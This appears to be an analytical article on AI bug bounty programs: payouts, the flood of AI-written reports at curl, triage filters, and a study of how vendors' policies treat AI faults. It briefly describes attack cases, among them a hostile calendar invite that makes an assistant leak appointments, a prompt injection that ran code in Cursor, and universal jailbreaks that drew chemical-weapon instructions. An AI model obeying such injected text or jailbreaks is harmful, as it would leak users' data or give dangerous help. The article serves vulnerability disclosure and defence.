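A researcher who spends 20 hours on a report with a 40% chance of earning $5,000 has an expected pay of $100 an hour. If AI tools let ten other people find the same fault that week, her chance of being first might fall to 5% and her expected pay to $12.50 an hour, even though the advertised reward is still $5,000. Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, made the same point to Help Net Security. She expects routine medium-severity faults to earn less, while faults that take deeper investigation may hold their value or earn more.

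Some programs have cut what they pay for minor findings. GitHub now sends company merchandise instead of money when a report leads to a fix but shows no significant security impact. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that only leads it to describe a risk in its documentation. It also pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause. When it published its rules in May 2026, Anthropic was working on a broad fix for bypasses of the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, and warned that new reports of them would probably be duplicates.

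Vendors also compete for skilled people. Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, said in Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that full-time bounty hunters concentrate on projects that pay, and that rewards let his project compete for their time. In March 2025, OpenAI raised its highest award from $20,000 to $100,000. By then it had rewarded 209 submissions in almost two years, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. Infosecurity Magazine later gave a total of 409, which implies about 200 more in the following year, nearly double the earlier rate. The higher award may have helped, but OpenAI also had more products by then, and researchers had better tools.

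OpenAI raised its bounties again in November 2026, to a new maximum of $172,000. Few people will ever find a fault that earns the maximum, so the increases for medium, high and critical faults probably matter more to most researchers. Help Net Security reported that the midpoints of those ranges more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI also applied the new bounties to reports still awaiting an award and topped up bounties from the previous 30 days. Without a rule like this, researchers who report promptly can earn less than those who wait, and people may hold back reports when they expect bounties to rise.

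OpenAI plans bonus pools for people who test new features, while Anthropic treats products in beta or research preview as "non-core" for their first month, which presumably lowers the award. Anthropic's rule saves money while its own staff are still finding the obvious faults. OpenAI's policy seems better when a new feature can already read users' private data, because attackers can exploit it right away.

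Many programs pay extra for a good report. The bonus compensates the researcher for work that the vendor's engineers would otherwise have to do. Google's multipliers can raise a $20,000 award to $30,000, and Microsoft sets different award amounts for different levels of report quality. OpenAI multiplies the base award for a high-quality report and adds a loyalty bonus that grows over five tiers.

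### Advertised prices

The table gives the amounts that each program advertised on the date shown.

| Program | Date | Advertised reward | Faults covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, AI products | October 2025 | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | AI faults |
| OpenAI, security | November 2026 | Up to $30,000 for a critical fault in a core product, $100,000 if exceptional, $172,000 with bonuses | Any security fault |
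| OpenAI, safety | March 2026 | Up to $7,500 | AI abuse and safety faults |
| Anthropic, security | May 2026 | $100 to $10,000 at launch | Any fault in its infrastructure or code |
| Microsoft, Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot | 2026 | $250 to $30,000 | AI faults and ordinary faults in these products |
| 0DIN | October 2026 | $500 to $15,000 | AI faults |

The last column matters when comparing programs. Google counts a fault as AI-related only if interaction with a model is an integral part of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. OpenAI's $172,000 reward is available for a fault that does not involve a model. Microsoft's Copilot program offers the full $30,000 for critical unsafe deserialization, a long-known fault in which software rebuilds objects from data an attacker controls.

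One version of Microsoft's Copilot bounty rules sets the minimum reward at $100, and another sets it at $250. ITPro's *Microsoft is increasing payouts for its Copilot bug bounty program* reported that the company has also paid up to $5,000 for moderate faults since February 2025.

0DIN caps rewards at $500 for low-severity reports, $2,500 for medium, $5,000 for high and $15,000 for severe. It pays only $500 to $1,000 for an ordinary jailbreak. The table omits the much larger prizes for universal jailbreaks, such as the $15,000 that Anthropic offered through a separate program in 2024, according to Axios.

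Companies can pay quite different rewards for the same fault. If a hostile calendar invitation makes an assistant leak the victim's private appointments, Google might pay up to $15,000 when the assistant is a flagship product. OpenAI's safety program would pay at most $7,500, according to Kovacs.

### What vendors have paid

Google paid more than $430,000 for AI bugs between October 2023 and October 2025. In 2024, it paid nearly $12 million for bugs of every kind. If it spread the AI payments evenly over the two years, they made up less than 2% of its 2024 bounty spending.

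Anthropic's bounty program has paid $550,835 in total, including $199,450 over one 90-day period with 429 reports. That is $465 per report received, which differs from the average award because the reports probably include duplicates, invalid reports and reports still awaiting a decision. Some of the money may also have gone to people who reported a fault before the 90 days began. If one report in four earned a reward, the average award was about $1,900, and if one in ten did, about $4,600.

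Microsoft's totals are easier to use because the money and the rewarded reports cover the same year. It paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports between July 2025 and June 2026, or about $7,900 per report, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. This average is a poor guide to awards for Copilot reports because it covers all of Microsoft's products. A few very large awards, up to $200,000, also raise it.

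Microsoft's spending rose from $17 million the year before, but the number of researchers it paid rose faster, from 344 to 562. The average per researcher therefore fell from about $49,000 to $36,000. Established researchers did not necessarily earn less, since newcomers may submit fewer reports. Microsoft had also begun paying for faults in third-party and open-source code, and ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports more than $800,000 in awards for newly eligible faults.

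The total on a program's HackerOne page can also be too low. curl's page showed $16,300, according to The Stack, although the project had paid out more than $100,000. The Internet Bug Bounty, a separate program, had paid curl's rewards for many years, which probably explains the difference.

### How many reports are valid

HackerOne's growth figures for AI reports count reports about AI, not reports written with it. Computer Weekly cites one of these figures, a 210% rise, in a passage about low-quality AI-generated submissions, though the figure doesn't measure those.

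Nobody has a good count of AI-written reports. Sprague says she can't give a reliable split because it is hard to tell whether a person, a model or both wrote a report. For all reports, she says submissions to bug bounty platforms have grown 2.8 times since January 2025 and valid reports have grown 1.9 times. The valid share has therefore fallen by about a third (1.9 / 2.8 = 0.68).

If 30 of 100 submissions were valid at the start, for example, 57 of 280 would be valid now, or about 20%. The other reports would have more than tripled, from 70 to 223. But Sprague says a growing share of reports is waiting for more information from the researcher or a decision from the program. Some of these may prove valid, so the final fall in the share of valid reports may be smaller.

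Her figure for valid reports looks high compared with HackerOne's annual totals, which rose only 9% in the year to June 2026. She may be comparing single months, or including a large increase over the summer.

Several platforms date the surge to February 2026, when AI companies released more capable models. Lee (2026) says in *Navigating the AI Wave* that HackerOne received more reports from July to September than in any earlier quarter, and 130% more than a year earlier. Lee, who runs HackerOne's triage, support and mediation teams, also says that the proportion of useful reports is rising. This is consistent with Sprague's figures if the proportion fell sharply in the spring and has only partly recovered.

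*AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) describes similar growth at two platforms for cryptocurrency projects. HackenProof received about 6,100 reports a month in the same quarter, 2.4 times as many as in the previous December. Submissions to Immunefi in the first nine months of 2026 were 136% higher than in the same months of 2025.

Lee is wrong, however, to describe January 2026 as a "human-only" era. curl had been struggling with AI-written reports for more than a year.

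### What happened at curl

curl's bounty worked well for years. It produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities from April 2019, and more than 15% of submissions described a real one, according to daniel.haxx.se's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog. In 2025 the rate fell below 5%. In May of that year, Stenberg said the project had not seen a single valid report made with AI help, in a post quoted by Willison. He began banning people who sent reports he judged to be AI slop.

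Sending bad reports can be profitable even if few of them earn a reward. Someone who spends five minutes generating a report with a 1% chance of earning $1,000 can expect to make $120 an hour. If each report takes an hour to check, the project's volunteers spend 100 hours, on average, for each $1,000 award.

Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, suggested to Computer Weekly that programs lower bounties to reduce the incentive. But halving the reward in this example still leaves the sender with $60 an hour and also halves a careful researcher's pay. Katie Moussouris, who pioneered Microsoft's bounties, argues that any payment can be enough for low-cost AI labour. If she is right, cutting bounties is probably a poor filter unless they fall to zero.

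curl did this at the end of January 2026 and moved its reporting to GitHub. It returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards. daniel.haxx.se's *curl security moves again* (2026) explains that GitHub's system emailed the full text of each report, gave the team nowhere to comment privately, and had no way to publish invalid reports. Anyone planning an unpaid program should check for these features first.

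The bad reports then nearly stopped. By April, 15% to 16% of submissions were again confirmed vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's summary of *High-Quality Chaos*, in which Stenberg (2026) wrote that slop was no longer a problem. By autumn the project had received hundreds of reports within a few months, and he believed AI had played some part in every one. A program that still rejects reports for sounding machine-written is relying on experience from 2025.

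Removing the money probably helped, but it can't explain all of the improvement. Better models arrived at almost the same time, and according to the daily.dev summary, maintainers of other large projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, described the same trend in an online poll.

Ending the bounty did not reduce curl's workload either. By May, reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *The pressure* (Willison, 2026). With twice the volume and three times the confirmed rate, curl has about six times as many real vulnerabilities to fix. Companies have a similar problem. Sprague says about 70% of security leaders report that validated findings arrive faster than their teams can address them.

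AI-written reports now more often exaggerate a fault than invent one. In November 2026, an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 vulnerability reports. Stenberg says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (daniel.haxx.se) that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Triage staff must therefore spend more of their time deciding whether a genuine bug could harm anyone.

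Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so that more volunteers can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a fault. A company with a hosted assistant could not sensibly copy this policy, because publishing an unfixed data leak would put its users' data at risk.

### Filters and their costs

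HackerOne responded in stages to the surge. In spring 2026, it asked customers to review their scope and rewards and to require a better record from researchers. It also made researchers explicitly responsible for their submissions, whether a person or a tool wrote the first draft. From July to September, it introduced identity checks and automatic closures, and in October it gave customers more control over the volume of reports to public programs. Other platforms and projects have adopted similar filters.

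| Filter | Example | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Paid programs on HackerOne and Bugcrowd | She must show who she is |
| Automatic closure | HackerOne | She may have to contest a wrong decision |
| Limit on open reports | Bugcrowd | She may have to wait before reporting again |
| Minimum record | Node.js, on HackerOne | She can't report through the platform |
| Private tier | Some programs | She needs an invitation or a track record |
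| Fee | Firedancer | She loses money if the report is a duplicate |

Identity checks make it harder for someone to return under a new name after a ban, though they don't test whether a report is any good. Bugcrowd found people using several accounts to spread out bad reports, and others trying to use the platform's verdicts to train AI systems. Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity* asks researchers for a live selfie and a government document. Some people will refuse, such as a researcher who uses a pseudonym because her government is hostile to security research. Stenberg says many of curl's reporters use pseudonyms, and that their age, employer and location don't matter to the team. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have left unpaid disclosure programs open without the check, so people who refuse it can still report faults but may have to give up the reward.

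Automatic closure saves the most work. HackerOne's agents handle almost half of all reports, closing clear cases of spam, duplicates and reports classed as "informative" or "not applicable". Lee says they match or beat human analysts on these simpler decisions, but he gives no error rate. If the agents closed 5,000 of every 10,000 reports and were wrong 1% of the time, they would wrongly close 50. Human analysts make mistakes too, and the time saved has helped HackerOne validate 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours.

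If a researcher comments on an automatically closed report, a person will review it. An experienced researcher will probably know this, but a newcomer may assume the decision is final and accept the loss of reputation. HackerOne should explain the right to a review in every closing message. It should also exempt reports of intermittent model faults from automatic closure, because a single test has a 50% chance of missing an attack that works half the time.

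Bugcrowd limits how many reports an account with poor results can have open at once. An account that reaches the limit can't submit more until staff have dealt with some of them. This restricts people who send hundreds of guesses but barely affects someone with one good finding. Bugcrowd also bans accounts that submit ten or more invalid reports. That makes sense if the reports are counted over a short period, but a lifetime limit of ten would eventually catch many honest researchers who submit often.

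Requiring a minimum record is much harder on newcomers. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) requires a Signal of at least 1.0. Signal is roughly the average change in reputation per report, so one resolved report (+7) and one marked not applicable (−5) would give 1.0. Since February 19, people with no Signal have had to contact Node.js' security team on Slack instead of reporting through HackerOne. The open-source project said it had received more low-quality reports over the holidays than its team could handle, so it had good reason to act. But if many programs adopted the rule, new researchers would have few places to build a record.

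Stenberg considered charging an entry fee but rejected the idea, arguing that international payments and refunds would create more work and that some people with real findings would stay away. Firedancer, a software project for the Solana cryptocurrency, introduced a fee in October 2026. Researchers who want a bounty must destroy one unit of Solana's currency for each report, and they don't get it back if the report is a duplicate. The Firedancer team never receives the money, so it at least doesn't profit from rejecting reports. A fee would discourage the person in the earlier example, whose reports are worth an average of $10 each. Immunefi handles duplicates more gently, with a tool that can flag them before the researcher submits.

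Newcomers are particularly useful for testing AI features that handle a company's ordinary business. Sprague thinks people's clearest advantage over AI tools is understanding how a business works, such as how someone might abuse a refund process. A person with no record on HackerOne who has worked in a refunds department might see at once how to cheat an assistant that issues refunds.

A public program for such an assistant should therefore let a newcomer have one or two reports open at a time, and raise the limit after the first valid one. It should ask for a working proof, as GitHub and Anthropic do, and a short opening paragraph in the researcher's own words. Stenberg recommends such a paragraph in *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, a guide on his blog. He says people who can't explain the problem in a few sentences don't yet understand it well enough to report it.

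## Judging what a program shows about its vendor's priorities

A bug bounty's rules are among the few public signs of which AI faults a vendor takes seriously. These rules are easy to misread because a vendor may exclude a fault for good reasons or handle it outside the bounty. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) is the first systematic comparison of how such rules treat AI faults, and it covers 264 AI vendors.

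### How the study worked

The researchers took their vendors from nine lists of AI products published by Gartner, a market-research company. The sample covers makers of models, apps, coding assistants and data platforms, but not companies that have merely added a chatbot to their website.

A search of vendors' websites, the bounty platforms and the wider web for ways to report a fault found 168 policy documents. About 40% of the sampled vendors ran a bounty, 16% ran an unpaid disclosure program, 21 vendors offered only a contact address or something similar, and 96 (36%) had no reporting channel.

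Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI faults. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each one by topic. Two of them labelled the same 100 passages independently and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

About half of model makers mentioned AI, as did fewer than one in five of the other companies. Only 8% of model makers had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine-learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that these platforms are harder for outsiders to reach and attack than a public chatbot.

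They also used archived pages to trace 205 changes to AI rules between 2018 and August 2025. The earliest came in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. They list the software company Asana as the first to accept prompt injection reports, but date this to March 2020 in one place and June 2020 in another. Both dates look too early, since the term came into general use only in 2022.

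Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023, at least 20 in 2024, and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025. The study ends too soon to include Google's separate AI program, OpenAI's public safety program or Anthropic's public bounty.

### Which faults the policies accept

Piao and colleagues counted 140 statements that a particular AI fault was in or out of scope. Some of their percentages are inconsistent. For hallucination, when a model invents an answer, they give an acceptance rate of 14% in one place and 17% in another. The table therefore gives their counts for some of the main categories.

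| Fault | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failed authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its parameters) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small because most vendors say nothing about any particular AI fault. Some of the labels are also hard to interpret. "Harmful or insecure output" seems to combine offensive text with output that is dangerous to other software, so some of the ten acceptances may cover only the second kind. Google's rules on prompt injection could almost count as either an acceptance or a rejection, since Google rejects an injection alone but pays for reports of a data leak it causes.

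Vendors most readily accept faults they describe by the security goal the attacker defeats, such as keeping data private. They accepted such faults in 29 of the 32 mentions in their policies.

### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles.

| Profile | Vendors | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | Say which AI reports they want, or where to send them |
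| Silent | 115 | Accept reports of faults but don't mention AI |
| Restrictive | 103 | Refuse AI reports or have no reporting channel |

Proactive vendors fall into three groups. Nine, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage AI reports and explain what qualifies. Another 29, such as Amazon and Apple, mostly add AI products or faults to their existing lists. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, directed AI problems to a separate channel that paid nothing. OpenAI has since opened a paid safety program, so it no longer belongs in this group.

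"Restrictive" is a misleading name for the last profile, because 96 of its 103 vendors have no channel for reporting faults of any kind and only seven explicitly refuse AI reports. A start-up without a security address has probably not taken a position on AI. Even an explicit refusal may be temporary, as the bank Nubank said of its own.

A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI isn't necessarily refusing AI reports either. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI, but the company patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Another 49 vendors whose policies don't mention AI use platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose forms let researchers choose an AI category even if the vendor has never considered one. A researcher with a serious finding should usually contact such a vendor before assuming it won't pay.

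The profiles also don't match the count of 48 vendors whose policies mention AI. The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53, which would make the share 20% instead of 18%, a minor difference.

### What the prices show

Only 33 programs published rewards that applied to AI faults. Twenty of them offered the same rewards for AI faults as for other faults. Nine offered more for AI faults than for most ordinary faults of similar severity, and four offered less. None offered more for an AI fault than its top reward for an ordinary one.

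The higher prices that some vendors pay for AI faults are some evidence that vendors do not regard such faults as trivial. But the higher-paying vendors often classed their AI products as "core assets", so the prices may reflect the importance of the product rather than the type of fault. The prices also apply only to faults that a vendor has agreed to accept.

### Content safety in public incidents

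Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents up to December 2024 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. The incidents involved 47 of the vendors. Content safety problems accounted for 41% of the incidents (26% discrimination and toxic content, 15% misinformation), but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems.

Comparing 41% with 5% overstates the gap, because the 5% is a share of all 264 vendors, including the 96 with no channel for any report. It amounts to about 13 vendors, or just over a quarter of the 48 that mention AI. By the same measure, only about 4% of vendors (10 of 264) accept reports of prompt injection, and few people would conclude that vendors care less about prompt injection than about toxic content.

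The incidents are also a poor measure of harm because the database relies heavily on press reports and public submissions. Reporters are likely to cover a chatbot that insults a customer, but they may never hear about a data leak that the vendor quietly fixes.

A fairer comparison includes only the policies that take a position. These rejected harmful or insecure output 12 times and accepted it 10 times, but never rejected improper access to data. The difference is still clear, and the vendors' reasons for it matter more than its size. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track harmful content through dedicated reporting channels and monitoring, but they don't argue that bounties should cover it.

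### Do vendors protect themselves before the public?

The counts could mean that vendors protect their own data and models first. Vendors accept reports of model extraction, which mainly hurts the model's owner, in nine of ten mentions. They accept reports of jailbreaks, which can endanger people who have never used the product, in only three of eleven. If vendors were equally willing to accept both, chance would produce a gap at least this large in favour of model extraction only about once in 170 comparisons. The difference is probably real, although vendors may copy each other's rules, which would make such a gap more likely to arise by chance than this calculation implies.

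Most security faults harm customers as well as vendors, which is evidence against this reading. When one customer can open another's files, the vendor may lose business, but the customer whose files are exposed loses privacy. Google's prices are also evidence against it. According to SecurityWeek, Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data, four times its maximum for a report of model theft.

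Vendors' usual defence is that a bounty suits faults with a discrete fix, which explains much but not all of the pattern. For example, someone can copy part of a model's behavior by asking it many ordinary questions, and the vendor can make this harder but can't simply patch it. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, have no general fix either, yet they are in scope in four of the five mentions.

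The reasons vendors gave for exclusions also suggest that fixability is only part of the explanation. Two vendors said a fault could not be patched, while eight cited a lack of demonstrated impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said the fault could not be reproduced consistently, and four considered the risk low.

How easily a harm can be demonstrated seems to explain the pattern better than self-interest or fixability. A researcher can show which file leaked or which setting changed, whereas a wrong answer does damage only if somebody relies on it. Vendors have a commercial reason to prioritize harms to themselves or their customers, but these are also the harms they can most easily verify.

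That explanation doesn't hold for a universal jailbreak that reveals how to make a weapon, because the potential harm is severe and a laboratory can verify the method. Suspicion would be reasonable if a laboratory offered no effective way to report such a jailbreak, so the other reporting channels matter.

### Reports that go somewhere else

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe trying several of these channels. Barton-Cooper works at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for their developers. Both have a stake in more outside testing, but readers can easily check their account of the forms.

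Google lets users give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that the tool sends no acknowledgement and has nowhere to describe how a jailbreak works. The tool is adequate for reporting a single rude answer, but Google can't learn much about a universal jailbreak from such a report.

An email address can be just as ineffective. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excludes model problems from its bounty and asks people to report them by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Although the company may handle other reports differently, this case shows why a reporting address alone is weak evidence of a vendor's priorities.

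Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may encourage companies to ignore reports, since a written record of a known risk could help someone prove negligence. They acknowledge that reports could also go unanswered because a safety team is understaffed or disorganized. Outsiders usually can't tell which explanation is right.

Private programs, by contrast, make a vendor look less active than it is. Ten vendors in the study ran private programs whose rules the researchers couldn't see. OpenAI's public rules exclude jailbreaks, but its private biology program offers rewards for universal ones. Someone who read only the public rules would wrongly conclude that OpenAI doesn't pay for jailbreaks.

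Vendors may also find these faults through their own staff or contractors. A short list of accepted faults therefore can't show how much a company spends on safety.

### A checklist for one program

A general promise to value security researchers is almost useless for comparing vendors, because all the policies in the study that mentioned AI included one. The items below are more informative.

| Item | What to look for | How it can mislead |
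|---|---|---|
| Scope | The products and harms that qualify | A private program may accept more |
| Exclusions | A reason for each, and another place to report | Nobody may read the other channel |
| Money paid | The total and number of AI rewards in a stated period | The vendor may rarely pay its advertised maximum |
| Time to fix | The median time, and how many reports remain open | An average of closed reports leaves out the slowest |
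| Retests | Whether outsiders repeat the attack and try variations | "Resolved" may mean only that the original wording fails |
| Published results | The testers, attempts, successes and failures | A vendor may publish only its better results |
| Safe harbor | A legal promise that covers the kind of testing proposed | The vendor may decide alone who acted in good faith |

Bounty payments and fixes deserve more weight than the wording of the rules, because the vendor has to spend money and staff time on them. A vendor that runs a narrow program but fixes leaks within a month helps its customers more than one that accepts every report and leaves them open for a year.

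A private program's non-disclosure agreement also shows its vendor's priorities. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, it should let a researcher warn governments and other affected laboratories, and describe a finding in general terms after a fix or a reasonable waiting period. A vendor that forbids even that general description is protecting its reputation as well as the public.

### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

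The table applies the checklist to public information about the three companies. "Not public" marks figures an outsider would need but can't get from the companies' published rules and results.

| Item | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI attacks on accounts and data, but not jailbreaks | Security faults and AI abuse in public, biological jailbreaks in private | Software faults in public, biological jailbreaks in private, cyber jailbreaks in an open channel |
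| Exclusions | Detailed reasons, with feedback tools in the products | Reasons, with a separate form | Little explanation, with an email address |
| Money paid | Over $890,000 for AI faults in 2025 | Recent averages, but the total for AI faults is not public | $550,835 through its bounty program, but the AI share is not public |
| Time to fix | Average not public | Average not public | Average not public |
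| Retests | Not public | Not public | New classifiers went back to researchers, but results for ordinary faults are not public |
| Published results | Yearly totals and results of live events | Counts of rewards, but jailbreak results are not public | Detailed results for several jailbreak tests |
| Safe harbor | General good-faith norms | Covers research on model behavior | Excludes adversarial testing of models |

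Google publishes the most useful payout figures. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports over $17 million in rewards for all faults, and AI faults received $890,000, or about 5% of that. Kovacs attributes the whole $890,000 to the new AI program, but TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* says that program paid $350,000 and that $890,000 was the total for all AI rewards. TechRadar's version is more likely because the program opened only in October.

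That leaves $540,000 for AI faults earlier in 2025, more than the $430,000 Google reported for the two years to October. The $430,000 total probably left out some rewards from live events.

An invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced more than 70 reports about AI and over $400,000 in rewards. If the $890,000 includes that money, Google paid nearly half of its AI rewards at that one event. The rewards averaged about $5,700 per report, close to the averages at Google's events in Las Vegas ($4,900) and Mexico City ($5,300), though its cloud event averaged about $12,300. Google therefore seems to pay about as much for accepted AI reports as for most others.

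Much less is public about Google's work on jailbreaks. It planned grants for jailbreak research in 2024, but its review of 2025 doesn't mention any. Google may do a great deal of this work internally, but its bounty rules can't show whether it does.

A program's advertised maximum reward is a poor guide to what it usually pays. In spring 2026, OpenAI's top security reward was $100,000, but the news site DIGIT found that recent payments averaged $590.95. The program had rewarded 417 faults by then, while OpenAI's new safety program had paid for two, at an average of $500. OpenAI has since raised its security rewards, so the average security payment may now be much higher.

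OpenAI's legal protection is broader than its program's scope suggests. An early version of its security rules extended safe harbor to research on model behavior, although this research normally earned no reward. OpenAI also said it might reward academic work on model safety in very limited cases, and it aimed to authorize publication within 90 days of a report. According to Kovacs, the safety program follows the same rules with several additions, so the safe harbor probably covers it too.

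Anthropic's rewards suggest that it gives biological jailbreaks a high priority. It offers up to $35,000 for a universal one, while its public bounty opened with a maximum of $10,000 for a software fault. OpenAI's top reward is higher for a security fault than for a universal jailbreak. These comparisons are rough because a universal jailbreak can take weeks to find.

Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks differently from biology jailbreaks. Its cyber program for Claude Fable 5 is unpaid, but anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may warn other vendors and may publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. Participants in the biology program can't reveal even a resolved jailbreak without consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does, since Anthropic opened the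 cyber channel after the US government intervened over Fable 5.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave are probably right about the timing, although the biology program's list of dangerous questions also gives Anthropic a reason to keep that program more secret. But they go too far in saying that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a biological jailbreak. Anthropic invites anyone to email jailbreaks to its model-safety team, although its safe harbor may not cover the testing that finds them.

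Anthropic's move from an unpaid program to a paid one may also have changed researchers' legal protection. HackerOne's record of the unpaid program shows that Anthropic had adopted the platform's standard safe harbor for software research. The paid program has Anthropic's own safe harbor, and the field for the standard one is empty in the program's May 2026 record. An empty field doesn't prove that Anthropic dropped the standard version.

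The most important information missing for all three companies is their repair figures. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for a fix. Individual cases may be unusually fast or slow, and HackerOne's 62-day average covers the whole platform, so neither shows how quickly a particular vendor usually works.

Each vendor could publish the number of valid AI reports that have been open for more than 90 days and the share of fixes that failed a retest. It could also publish how many reports of harmful content it received through other channels and how many led to a change. None of these figures would help an attacker, and they would show whether the faults a vendor excludes from its bounty still get its attention.
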